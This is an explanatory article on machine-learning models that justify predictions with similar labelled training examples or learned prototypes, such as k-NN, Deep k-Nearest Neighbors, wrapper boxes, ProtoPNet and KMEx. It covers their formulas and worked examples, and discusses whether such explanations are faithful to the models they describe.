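# Self-explaining models that justify predictions by similar labelled examples

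## What it means to explain a prediction by similar cases

A neighbour explanation justifies a machine-learning model's prediction by showing training examples that are close to the new case under some distance or similarity measure, each with its known label. For example, a lender's model might predict that an applicant who earns $5,000 a month will default on a $40,000 loan. Alongside the prediction, the applicant would see the three most similar past borrowers. The closest earned $5,200 a month, borrowed $43,000 and repaid. The other two earned $4,000 and $3,500, borrowed $50,000 each, and defaulted.

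Neighbour explanations are a kind of case-based explanation, which justifies a prediction by past cases or prototypes drawn from them. They suit people who already argue from precedent, such as doctors and lawyers. The lender's display could come from a model that computed its answer from those three borrowers, or from one that computed its answer in some other way, with a separate program looking up the borrowers afterwards. How well the examples describe the rule behind the answer depends on which of these happened, and also on details of the rule that the display may leave out.

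### The k-nearest-neighbour rule

The simplest model that predicts from similar cases is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) describes it in two stages. The classifier first finds the k training examples nearest to the new case, then uses their labels to determine its class. It keeps the training examples in memory and uses them only when a new case arrives. In the basic version, every numeric feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two cases is the sum of the differences between their feature values. If the lender's records cover salaries up to $10,000 and loans up to $100,000, the new applicant is at (0.50, 0.40) and the borrower who repaid is at (0.52, 0.43), so the distance between them is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

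With k = 3 and a plain majority vote, two defaults beat one repayment. It often makes sense to give nearer neighbours more weight, and Cunningham and Delany's first formula for this divides each vote by the distance:

$$\text{Vote}(y)=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{1}{d(q,x_c)^{p}}\;\mathbf{1}(y_c=y)$$

Here q is the new case, x_c is one of its k neighbours, y_c is that neighbour's label, and the last term equals 1 when that label is y and 0 otherwise. The exponent p is normally 1. A second formula replaces the fraction with e^(−d), which falls off more gently at short distances. The table applies all three rules to the lender's case, using numbers calculated from the formulas rather than taken from an example by Cunningham and Delany.

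| Past borrower | Outcome | Distance | Plain vote | Weight 1/d | Weight e^(−d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,200 salary, $43,000 loan | repaid | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 0.95 |
| $4,000 salary, $50,000 loan | defaulted | 0.20 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 |
| $3,500 salary, $50,000 loan | defaulted | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0.78 |
| **Total, repaid / defaulted** | | | 1 / 2 | 20 / 9 | 0.95 / 1.60 |
| **Prediction** | | | default | repay | default |

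The same three borrowers yield opposite predictions under different weightings, so a list of neighbours alone omits part of the rule. A fuller display also gives the distances. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicts that a patient is free of Covid from the five nearest past patients, and a table lists their features and distances.

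The choice of distance matters as much as the weighting, because it determines which examples are the neighbours. Cunningham and Delany illustrate this with the points A = (1, 1), B = (5, 1) and C = (4, 4), using a distance with an adjustable exponent. Exponent 1 adds up the differences in each feature, exponent 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance, and larger exponents put more weight on the feature where two points differ most. B is 4 away from A at every exponent. C is 6 away at exponent 1, 4.24 at exponent 2 and 3.78 at exponent 3, where it replaces B as A's nearest neighbour.

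### Embeddings

Salary and loan size are features on which a simple distance makes some sense. Raw images, recordings and texts are harder. Two recordings with the same shape can be far apart in straight-line distance because one starts slightly later, and Cunningham and Delany point out that a colour histogram can place an image far from a slightly darker copy of itself. Modern systems therefore pass each input through an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and measure distance between embeddings. If h(x) is the embedding of input x, the distance between two inputs is usually

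$$d(x,x')=\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2$$

which is straight-line distance in the space of embeddings. Training shapes that space, so that inputs which differ in irrelevant ways can end up close together.

Another reason to measure distance there is that distances on raw inputs reveal more about the data than about the model, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) report in their survey of the field, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. This is because a fixed distance on raw inputs picks the same neighbours for every model trained on the same data, however differently those models work.

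Differences between embeddings are harder to interpret than differences between the original features. A loan officer can judge whether a salary gap of $200 is small. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) starts from a network that represents each row of a table by 512 numbers, and a small gap in those numbers has no such everyday meaning.

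A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the accounts in a social network and the friendships between them. Each node has features, and some nodes have a label, such as "fraudulent". A graph neural network (GNN) predicts the missing labels by message passing. In each round, it updates every node's embedding by combining it with the embeddings of the connected nodes, so after two rounds a node's embedding reflects nodes up to two edges away. In graph theory, a node's neighbours are the nodes connected to it, but in a neighbour explanation they are the nodes similar to it, and two fraudulent accounts can be similar without being connected. *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai and Wang, 2021) introduced SE-GNN, a model that searches for the nearest labelled nodes, ranked by similarity of features and of surrounding structure. It compares features through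 embeddings because raw features can be noisy and sparse.

### Early history

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea of predicting from the nearest example to the *Book of Optics* by the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen, who used it to explain how people recognise objects by sight. Fix and Hodges began the mathematical analysis of the method in two unpublished reports in 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Cover and Hart showed that, with unlimited data, the rule's error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any method can achieve. Chen and Shah list interpretability among the reasons for the method's lasting popularity, because the neighbours are evidence for the prediction and, when it is wrong, often give a clue to why.

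Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting solutions to old ones. In the standard description by Aamodt and Plaza, a system retrieves similar cases, reuses their solutions, revises the result and retains it for next time. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, a paper critical of case-based explanation, notes that such explanations involve only retrieval and reuse, with no step that adapts the old case to the new circumstances.

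In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed using cases to explain models that do not themselves reason from cases. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes their method, which they applied to a small neural network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction, Caruana's group took the activations of the network's hidden layer for the new patient, measured their straight-line distance to the activations for every training patient, and showed the closest patients. The group reported no trials with users. At about the same time, a group in South Korea measured distance on the input features instead, weighting each feature by its importance to the network. One way to measure importance was to set the feature to zero and record how much the output changed. In the mid-2000s, a group in Ireland slightly altered the features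 of the new case, observed how the network's answers changed, and used the result to weight the search around that case.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) named this approach "explanation by example", the name under which many later papers cite it, and credited the approach to Caruana and colleagues. He illustrates it with a model that classifies a tumour as malignant because the model treats it as similar to certain other tumours. Later methods, such as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (2018) and SE-GNN, use the examples to make the prediction as well as to explain it.

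### Self-explaining and post-hoc use

In a self-explaining model, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction. Plain k-NN is the clearest case, because its answer is fully determined by the nearest training samples, with no approximation, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) points out. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the prediction. For example, Caruana's pneumonia network would have given the same prediction if nobody had searched for similar patients to explain it.

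Current self-explaining models often combine an opaque encoder with a transparent vote among labelled examples. Miftachov and colleagues replace the last layer of a network for tabular data with a simple function that turns similarity into weight, so each prediction is a weighted average of training labels, and anyone can inspect the weights. They add that the weights can be read as similarity only if the new case and the stored examples go through the same embedding function. Otherwise the weights still produce the prediction, but they do not measure closeness in any shared space.

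Dodge argues that case-based explanation is sound for k-NN and close relatives, and a bad idea for most other models. His best evidence comes from his earlier study of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each explanation reported what share of the people with identical features had done so. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of those people had the predicted label, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. This cannot happen with an unweighted vote between two classes if the display shows all the voters, because the prediction is the majority label. With a weighted vote, the neighbours can appear to contradict the prediction. In the table above, the 1/d rule predicts repayment although two of the three neighbours defaulted, and a reader needs the weights to see that there is no contradiction.

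Recent work has tried to narrow the gap between post-hoc explanations and the networks they explain. In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from an ordinary trained network, which does not show which training cases support a decision. They fit a linear model on the network's embeddings for each possible action, then rewrite its score exactly as a sum over training cases, with each case's outcome multiplied by a coefficient. Coefficients can be negative, and Yan and colleagues interpret them as the relevance of each case only when none are. They also prove that the fitted model and the network choose the same action whenever the fitted model's top action outscores the next by more than twice the largest difference between the two models' scores. The explanation remains post-hoc because the two models can still reach the same choice through different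 computations.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should measure the two separately, and that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the system's help, although the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

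Later experiments support the separation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to stop models from relying on misleading shortcuts, and found that neither plausibility nor robustness was enough to infer fidelity, its term for faithfulness. One method made models more robust but lowered their fidelity score. Those explanations highlighted parts of the input, so the result applies to neighbour explanations only by analogy. The analogy is close, because three well-chosen borrowers presented as similar cases look equally persuasive whether or not the model used them.

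A self-explaining design does not guarantee faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be tested. Testing is needed because, as Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) show in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, networks that predict from prototypes can give several inputs the same explanation but different predictions. The claim is also difficult to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes assessing faithfulness as an open problem, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg advise asking how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

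### Three questions about a neighbour explanation

A reader of a neighbour explanation may want to know which examples determined the prediction, why those examples count as similar to the new case, and whether their labels justify the prediction. Answering one of these questions well may not answer the others.

Knowing which examples determined a prediction requires knowing the rule the model used to make it. If a lender's model takes a vote among 50 borrowers and shows three of them, the other 47 may have determined the result. Under some weighting schemes, every training example contributes to the prediction, and the nearest few may account for little of it. The examples shown in a post-hoc explanation may have played no part in the prediction.

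The reason a model treats examples as similar is harder to see from the display. Poché and colleagues describe a person who sees two red, round objects and assumes that colour matters, when the model responds to shape. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, had already warned that a user shown only the nearest neighbour may not see why it is relevant. A model can show its full vote without explaining why the examples are similar, because the encoder determines the similarity.

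Whether the labels justify the prediction depends partly on facts about the world. Dodge quotes a sample explanation from a study of whether people see algorithmic decisions as just. In it, an insurance customer learns that a similar driver, Claire, aged 38 and with 18 years' experience, had one accident in the following year. Dodge thinks this describes the decision without justifying it. One driver's accident is weak evidence about another's, and the comparison leaves out things that may matter more, such as drinking or willingness to take risks. Labels can also be wrong. Keane and Kenny show a handwritten 6 that a network classifies as a 0; the nearest training images also look like 6s but are labelled 0. Those neighbours help diagnose the mistake but give no reason to believe the prediction.

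## Models that predict by a vote of stored examples

Most neural network classifiers end in a layer that turns an embedding into a score for each class. A vote among stored training examples can replace that layer, and the network does not need to be retrained.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) lets the training examples nearest to an input vote at every layer of a network. Early layers respond to simple shapes and colours and later ones to more abstract patterns, so an image can have different neighbours at different layers. Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that when a network misclassifies an image, some layer must have moved it away from its true class, and the neighbours' labels should show which one.

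The method starts from an ordinary trained network and stores each layer's output for every training example. It then handles a new input x in four steps.

1. At each layer λ, it finds the k training examples whose outputs are most similar to the new input's, and collects their labels in a list Ω_λ.
2. For each possible label j, it counts how many of the collected labels differ from j. This count is the "nonconformity" of j:

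$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\bigl|\{\,i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\,\}\bigr|$$

3. It compares the count with those of a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. For each of these, the method has already counted the neighbours that disagree with the true label. If A is the list of those counts, the score of label j is the share of them that are at least as high:

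$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

4. It predicts the label with the highest score. That score is the prediction's "credibility", and 1 minus the second-highest score is its "confidence".

In an invented example, a two-layer network classifies handwritten digits and k is 5, so a new image has ten neighbours, five from each layer. The calibration set has 20 images. Eight of them have no disagreeing neighbours, eight have between one and three, two have four, one has six and one has eight.

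| Label | Votes at layer 1 | Votes at layer 2 | Disagreeing labels | Calibration images with at least as many | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The model predicts a 4, with a confidence of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.20. Confidence is high because no other label has much support, but credibility is low because only a fifth of the calibration images had as little support for their true label as this image has for a 4. If nine of the ten neighbours had been 4s, credibility would have been 0.60.

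These formulas imply that the prediction is a plain vote, though Papernot and McDaniel do not claim this. Except in ties, the label with the fewest disagreeing neighbours has the highest score, so the model predicts the most common label among the neighbours from all layers. The calibration set affects only ties, confidence and credibility. The full list of neighbours is therefore a complete explanation of the prediction, and a training image that is close at several layers appears in it several times.

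That list can be long. Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer, so a network with four layers would use 300. Accuracy was close to the original network's, at 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits and 90.9% against 90.6% on photographs of house numbers. Credibility also helped detect unfamiliar inputs. When the digit model received images of letters, its average credibility was 6%, while the original network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 33%. These results are from 2018 and are limited to small images. Later systems have mostly kept the vote but taken it at a single layer.

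Papernot and McDaniel showed much less than the full vote when they demonstrated neighbours as explanations. A well-known image network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". They displayed the ten nearest training images from the predicted class, using only the last hidden layer, so any neighbours with other labels were left out. Seven of the images showed black players and three showed white players, often with a ball in the air. After they cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed white tennis players. They conjectured that the ball had contributed to the first prediction. The best evidence for this is that cropping it out changed the prediction.

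### Wrapper boxes

In *Interpretable by Design*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) use a simpler arrangement called a wrapper box. They train a language model on a task and then freeze it. They run every training text through the model, average each text's word embeddings at the next-to-last layer, and fit a simple classifier to these averages. The classifier makes the prediction, and the explanation is the set of training texts that determined its answer.

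They tried three classifiers. The first is k-NN with five neighbours and an unweighted vote. The second is a decision tree, which groups texts by a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers in the embedding and gives a new text the majority label of its group. The third, which they call L-means, divides the training texts into as many clusters as there are classes and gives a new text the majority label of the cluster whose centre is nearest.

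One task was to decide whether a statement is toxic, using 9,900 machine-written statements with human labels from the ToxiGen dataset. The other was to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, using about 569,000 pairs from the e-SNLI dataset. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent and the change, in percentage points, when each classifier made the predictions instead.

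| Task | Network | Original accuracy | k-NN | Decision tree | L-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | BART-large | 80.9 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Toxicity | DeBERTa-large | 82.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Toxicity | Flan-T5-large | 81.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sentence pairs | BART-large | 90.3 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| Sentence pairs | DeBERTa-large | 91.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Sentence pairs | Flan-T5-large | 90.9 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

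The two models can have similar accuracy but give different answers. Su and colleagues write that the predictions of a wrapper box and its network often differ. They do not report how often, but limits can be calculated from their published scores. The toxicity test had 940 statements. DeBERTa correctly flagged 210 of them as toxic and wrongly flagged 88. The k-NN wrapper box correctly flagged 194 and wrongly flagged 63. The two must therefore have differed on at least 16 toxic and 25 harmless statements, or 4.4% of the test. They differed on at most 33.5%, which would happen if they never made a mistake on the same statement. For the sentence pairs, the same kind of calculation gives a range from 0.8% to 17.3%.

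### Accuracy, completeness and the number of examples

Su and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity. If a classifier uses n examples and the display shows all of them, the explanation is complete, but a large n overwhelms the reader. Showing fewer than n makes the explanation easier to read but less faithful. Reducing n keeps the explanation short and complete but may reduce accuracy.

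Using only a few neighbours seems to harm k-NN's results little on these tasks, since Su and colleagues found similar results for every k they tried from 1 to 9. The other classifiers use far more examples for each prediction. Each group in their decision trees had at least 20 texts. One of the two L-means clusters for toxicity contained 5,180 statements, 5,154 of them harmless, so a complete list of the votes behind a "harmless" prediction would be thousands of lines long.

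Shortening the list of neighbours can produce an explanation that contradicts the prediction. In one example from Su and colleagues, the input is a statement that government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. The k-NN wrapper box classified it as harmless because most of its neighbours had that label, although the nearest training statement, which makes nearly the same point about society, was labelled "harmful". Su and colleagues suggest that when a display shows only some of the neighbours, it could show the nearest ones whose majority label matches the prediction. That would make the explanation more plausible by removing the apparent contradiction, but no more faithful, because users would not see that the closest example had the opposite label.

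Even a complete list of examples can mislead a reader about how much the prediction depends on them. Su and colleagues measured how many training examples they had to remove before a prediction changed. For k-NN, which predicts from the five nearest examples, the median was 211 on the toxicity task and 77.5 on the sentence pairs. When they removed a neighbour, the next nearest took its place and usually had the same label, so many other sets of five would have produced the same prediction. With the decision tree, removing examples from the new text's own group and refitting the tree changed the prediction for only 12% of toxicity cases and 3% of sentence pairs.

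Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, try to shorten the list by choosing examples that are not redundant. Their model classifies whole graphs, in this case molecules. It retrieves the 50 training graphs nearest to the new one and then looks for weights θ, none of them negative, that best reconstruct the new graph's representation from theirs:

$$\min_{\theta\ge 0}\ \Bigl\lVert \phi(x)-\sum_{i}\theta_i\,\phi(x_i)\Bigr\rVert^2$$

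Here φ maps an embedding into a space where a function called a kernel measures similarity. The prediction is the average of the training labels, weighted by θ. When two neighbours carry much the same information about the new graph, one of them usually gets a weight of zero, so only a few examples make up the whole vote. A graph with zero weight may still be very similar to the new one, so the examples that vote are not always the nearest. Bolević and colleagues do not report how many examples typically remain.

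On one dataset, the vote was more accurate than the network's original classifier when the comparison used the version of the network that had scored best on validation data. At one point in training, for instance, the vote was 82.7% accurate and the classifier 77.9%. With the version from the end of training, the vote generally did worse. The voting method was the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the embeddings.

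### The vote and the embedding

When a model predicts by an unweighted k-NN vote on embeddings, a complete list of the neighbours and their labels explains the vote exactly, because anyone can count the labels and get the model's answer. The list does not explain why the encoder placed the new case near those examples. For the toxicity model, a reader can verify that three of five neighbours are labelled "toxic" but cannot tell whether the encoder placed them near the new case because of their insults, their topic or their sentence structure.

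Su and colleagues acknowledge that a model may measure similarity differently from how a person would judge it. Their experiments with larger language models illustrate this. Simple classifiers sometimes performed badly on the raw embeddings, so the researchers first fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and measured distance between its output scores. With two classes, those scores amount to a single number, so the "similar" statements are those with nearly the same toxicity score, whatever they are about. The neighbours still determine the answer exactly, but they may have little in common except the toxicity score the model gave them.

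The neighbours that explain the vote's answer also don't explain the original network's answer when the two differ. In an extreme case, Papernot and McDaniel made small changes to images of digits to fool the network, and its accuracy fell to 0.7%. The vote across layers was right on 94.4% of the same images, so the two models gave different answers on at least 93.7% of them. They agree much more often in ordinary use, but a user who wants to know why the network gave an answer still has to check that the vote gave the same one. Even then, the network may have reached it by a different computation.

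Training examples also influence predictions in a way that the vote does not show, because they helped to train the encoder. When Su and colleagues removed examples to see whether a prediction changed, they did not retrain the encoder. Their counts therefore measure what the vote depends on, but not what the model would have predicted if it had been trained without those examples.

### Explaining distance by features

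Chen and Shah suggest examining the neighbours of misclassified validation cases to help choose a better feature space or distance. Researchers have tried to explain individual matches by identifying the features that made two cases close.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) observes that neighbours with many features may be too complex for a person to interpret. It studies "abductive" explanations, which are sets of feature values in the new case that guarantee its prediction, whatever the other features are. For example, suppose a lender's 1-NN model stores two borrowers with different salaries and the same loan size. An applicant's salary alone is then an abductive explanation, because changing the applicant's loan size cannot change which borrower is nearer. A list of neighbours does not make clear which features are enough for the prediction.

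Another approach gives each feature a score. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), the method takes the nearest training examples from the predicted class c and from the other class, and finds the average distance to each group on each feature. The explanation is the difference:

$$e=D_{\neg c}-D_c$$

A positive score means that the new case is closer to the predicted class on that feature. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the lender's applicant from the previous section differed from the borrower who repaid by 0.02 in salary and 0.03 in loan size, and from the nearest defaulter by 0.10 in each. A 1-NN model predicts repayment, and the scores are +0.08 for salary and +0.07 for loan size. With k = 3 and a plain vote, the model predicts default. The scores, which still compare one borrower from each class, become −0.08 and −0.07. Both features then appear to count against the prediction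 because the scores measure distance, while the vote only counts borrowers.

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, tie the scores more closely to the vote. They rewrite a two-class k-NN model as a small network with exactly the same decision boundary. Its first layer compares each example u_i of one class with each example u_j of the other:

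$$z_{ij}=2(u_i-u_j)^{\top}\Bigl(x-\frac{u_i+u_j}{2}\Bigr)=\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2-\lVert x-u_i\rVert^2$$

Multiplying out the first form gives the second, a derivation added here for clarity. The expression is positive when x is closer to u_i. Two further layers select the comparison that decides the vote. With k = 3, a class wins if its second-nearest example is closer than the other class's second-nearest, because it then has at least two of the three votes. In general, the deciding example in each class is the (k + 1)/2-th nearest.

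The method then divides the result among the features, averaging over several examples around the deciding ones. In the simplest setting, with a single pair of examples, a feature's share is its part of the difference in squared distance (again a derivation). For the 1-NN lender, salary contributes 0.10² − 0.02² = 0.0096 and loan size 0.10² − 0.03² = 0.0091. Bley and colleagues recommend a slightly different setting for k-NN, under which the shares need not add up exactly to the total difference in squared distance.

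They tested the scores by replacing features with plausible values, in order of supposed importance, and recording how soon the prediction changed. On 9 of 11 datasets, their method identified the important features of k-NN models better than two general-purpose methods. On small chest X-ray images, it scored 0.19 and the better of the two alternatives scored 0.85, on a scale from −1 to 1 where lower is better. On data about the strength of concrete, the scores were 0.75 and 0.79. The method takes about as much computing time as two ordinary predictions.

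These tests used measurements and pixels as features, not the embeddings of a deep network. The same calculation in a wrapper box would find which of the embedding's numbers made two texts close, but someone would still have to trace those numbers back through the encoder to the words. Bley and colleagues also show how much an explanation can depend on the representation. They trained similarity-based models to predict how electric charge spreads over a molecule, using two standard ways of describing the positions of its atoms. Both models relied on oxygen atoms at the edge of the molecule, but one used mainly long distances between atoms and the other mainly short ones. The scores describe how a model uses the representation it receives, but they don't explain why the representation has that form, which in a deep network depends on the encoder.

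### Highlighting matching parts

For images, a display can mark the parts of the new case and the neighbour that the network treats as alike. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) does this for ordinary image networks without changing their predictions. The network's last image-processing layer has a grid of cells, each with a list of numbers describing one region of the picture. The method finds the cell that contributes most to the prediction and retrieves the 50 nearest training images. It then searches the cells that were important to the network's response to those images for the one with the most similar numbers. The user sees a box around each of the two matching regions.

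Kenny and colleagues designed a second version for networks without such a grid. It divides images into patches of similar pixels. To test whether the selected patches mattered, they hid those patches in the training images, trained the network further and measured its accuracy. On photographs of birds, accuracy fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they hid random patches. On ImageNet, which is much more varied, the figures were 65.7% and 68.4%. The selected patches carried more useful information than random ones, though the difference on ImageNet was small. This supports the choice of regions in general, but it does not confirm Kenny and colleagues' stronger reading that the network learned a feature from the particular image on display. Two regions can have similar embeddings even if the network learned to recognise the feature from thousands of other pictures.

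Highlighting also affects how people judge mistakes. For example, a network labels a pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the boxes mark lemon flesh in both images. Kenny and colleagues asked 163 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether such labels were correct. In one of two sets of images, the average rating for ambiguous mistakes was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The difference is small and comes from an unplanned analysis. Kenny and colleagues consider the higher ratings appropriate because the pie has lemons on it, but they recognise the ethical concern that boxes can make wrong answers look less wrong.

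A pair of boxes partly explains why two images count as similar by showing the user where to look, but it does not identify the property that matters there, which may be colour, shape or texture. The choice of neighbour also depends on the search, since the best-matching region may belong to the fortieth-nearest image, which the network did not use for its prediction.

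## Models that compare inputs with learned prototypes

A model that predicts by a vote among stored examples may show any of its training cases as justification, so nobody can review all the possibilities beforehand. Prototype models replace the stored examples with a small, fixed set of learned vectors, each representing a class or part of one. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) note in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* that this lets users see what a model has learned without examining the whole dataset. In one of their experiments, 50 prototypes take the place of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so a person could review every prototype before the model makes any predictions.

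A learned vector is a list of numbers, however, so designers need a way to turn it into something a person can see. An earlier network by Li and colleagues used a decoder, a second network that generates an image from an embedding. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs. They designed ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network", to work without a decoder.

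### ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with parts of training images. Chen and colleagues trained it to identify 200 bird species, which it does in three steps.

1. The encoder turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell contains the embedding of one patch of the photograph, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. There are ten for each species, or 2,000 in all. The network measures the distance from prototype p_j to each of the 49 patch embeddings z, converts the distances into similarities and keeps the highest:

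$$s_j=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

3. A final linear layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to give a score for each species. The species with the highest score is the prediction.

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when a patch matches a prototype perfectly. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at a squared distance of zero, 4.6 at 0.01 and 0.7 at 1.

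Each prototype belongs to one species. Its weight starts at 1 for that species and at −0.5 for every other. The last stage of training adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on arguments of the form "this is one species because it does not look like another". The table shows part of the score calculation for "red-bellied woodpecker". Chen and colleagues report the first two similarities for a photograph of that bird. The third is invented, and the final weights are assumed.

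| Prototype | Similarity | Starting weight | Contribution | Final weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1 | 6.499 | 1 | 6.499 |
| Wing of a red-bellied woodpecker | 4.392 | 1 | 4.392 | 1 | 4.392 |
| Head of another species | 1.200 | −0.5 | −0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **10.291** | | **10.891** |

The full score includes all ten woodpecker prototypes, and a reader who wants to know why the model chose woodpecker must also look at the scores of the closest competing classes. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, list as one drawback of such models that the number of comparisons to review grows with the number of prototypes per class.

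Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. Besides rewarding correct predictions, it pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes the image's patches away from prototypes of other species. The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same class:

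$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal{Z}_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

Here 𝒵_j contains every patch embedding from that class's training images. The third stage adjusts only the final layer's weights, so each prototype remains the embedding of a real patch, such as the head of a particular woodpecker.

Projection can change predictions because it moves the prototypes. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two classes are far enough apart. With m prototypes per class, the required gap is 2m log((1+δ)(2−δ)), where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far the prototypes may move. For ten prototypes per class, their formula gives a gap of between 13.9 and 16.2 points, which is more than any single prototype with a weight of 1 can contribute if ε is 0.0001. The theorem therefore applies only to very confident predictions.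 Any change in predictions affects the network's accuracy but not the faithfulness of its explanations, because the network uses the projected prototypes to make its later predictions.

To illustrate a prediction, ProtoPNet stretches each prototype's 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and displays it as a heatmap. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. It makes the picture of the prototype in the same way, using the training image from which the prototype came. A user sees, for example, a box around the new bird's head next to a box around the head of a known woodpecker.

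The stretching assumes that each cell describes the square of about 32 by 32 pixels at the same position in the photograph. But a deep encoder mixes information from across the image, so a cell's embedding can depend on pixels far outside its square. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) proved in *Keep the Faith* that the assumption fails in general. The heatmap also shows the similarities of all 49 cells, although only the highest one is used in the score.

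Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with six ordinary networks on cropped bird photographs. It was more accurate than two of them, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate than the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes. The networks date from 2018 or earlier, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, SIC's developers reported that their model, which uses newer encoders and whole-image prototypes, had accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks.

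### KMEx

ProtoPNet needs its own training procedure, but Gautam and colleagues' method, KMEx ("K-Means Explainer"), converts an already trained network. Like a wrapper box, it keeps the encoder and replaces only the final classifier.

It computes the embeddings of all training images in a class, then clusters them with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around shared centres. These centres become the prototypes. A new image gets the class of the prototype nearest to its embedding. Gautam and colleagues stress that the result is a new model, not a post-hoc explanation of the old one.

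They tested KMEx on ResNet34, an image network, using 20 prototypes per class for photographs of faces and five per class for the other datasets. They also trained a version of ProtoPNet whose prototypes represented whole images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, the share of ProtoPNet's prototypes that were never the closest to any training image, and how far each model's heatmaps diverged from those of the original network.

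| Dataset | Original accuracy | KMEx accuracy | Unused prototypes, ProtoPNet | Divergence, ProtoPNet | Divergence, KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4 | 99.4 | 61% | 0.749 | 0.130 |
| Clothing | 92.4 | 92.3 | 58% | 1.071 | 0.105 |
| House numbers | 92.6 | 92.4 | 49% | 0.906 | 0.115 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 85.6 | 85.3 | 17% | 0.896 | 0.117 |
| Objects (STL-10) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 22% | 2.598 | 0.461 |
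| Sketches | 86.5 | 86.6 | 16% | 0.898 | 0.088 |
| Faces | 98.5 | 98.3 | 70% | 4.785 | 0.717 |

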